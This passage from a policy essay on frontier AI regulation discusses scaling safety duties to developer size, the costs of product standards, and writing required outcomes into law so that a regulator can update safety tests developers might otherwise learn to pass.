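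Lawmakers can reduce this problem by scaling duties to the size of the developer. The original FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, did this, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Scaling makes sense for audits and paperwork, but less so for the required safety level, because a small company's model can help with an attack as effectively as a large one's. The government could instead pay for small developers' tests and hold all developers to the same safety level.

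Shapiro found that even the best standard generally also excludes products that some people reasonably want. A researcher who works alone on an isolated computer, for instance, might lose access to a cheap model that would have put nobody else at risk. This loss is easier to justify when the standard protects third parties than when it only protects buyers from their own choices.

If a law names a particular test, that test may stay in force long after nearly every model passes it, or after developers have learned to pass it without making their models safer. Lawmakers can avoid this by writing the required outcome into the law, such as no effective help with biological weapons, and letting a regulator update the test. Developers would be less certain about what they will have to pass next year, but they would also find it harder to prepare only for the test.
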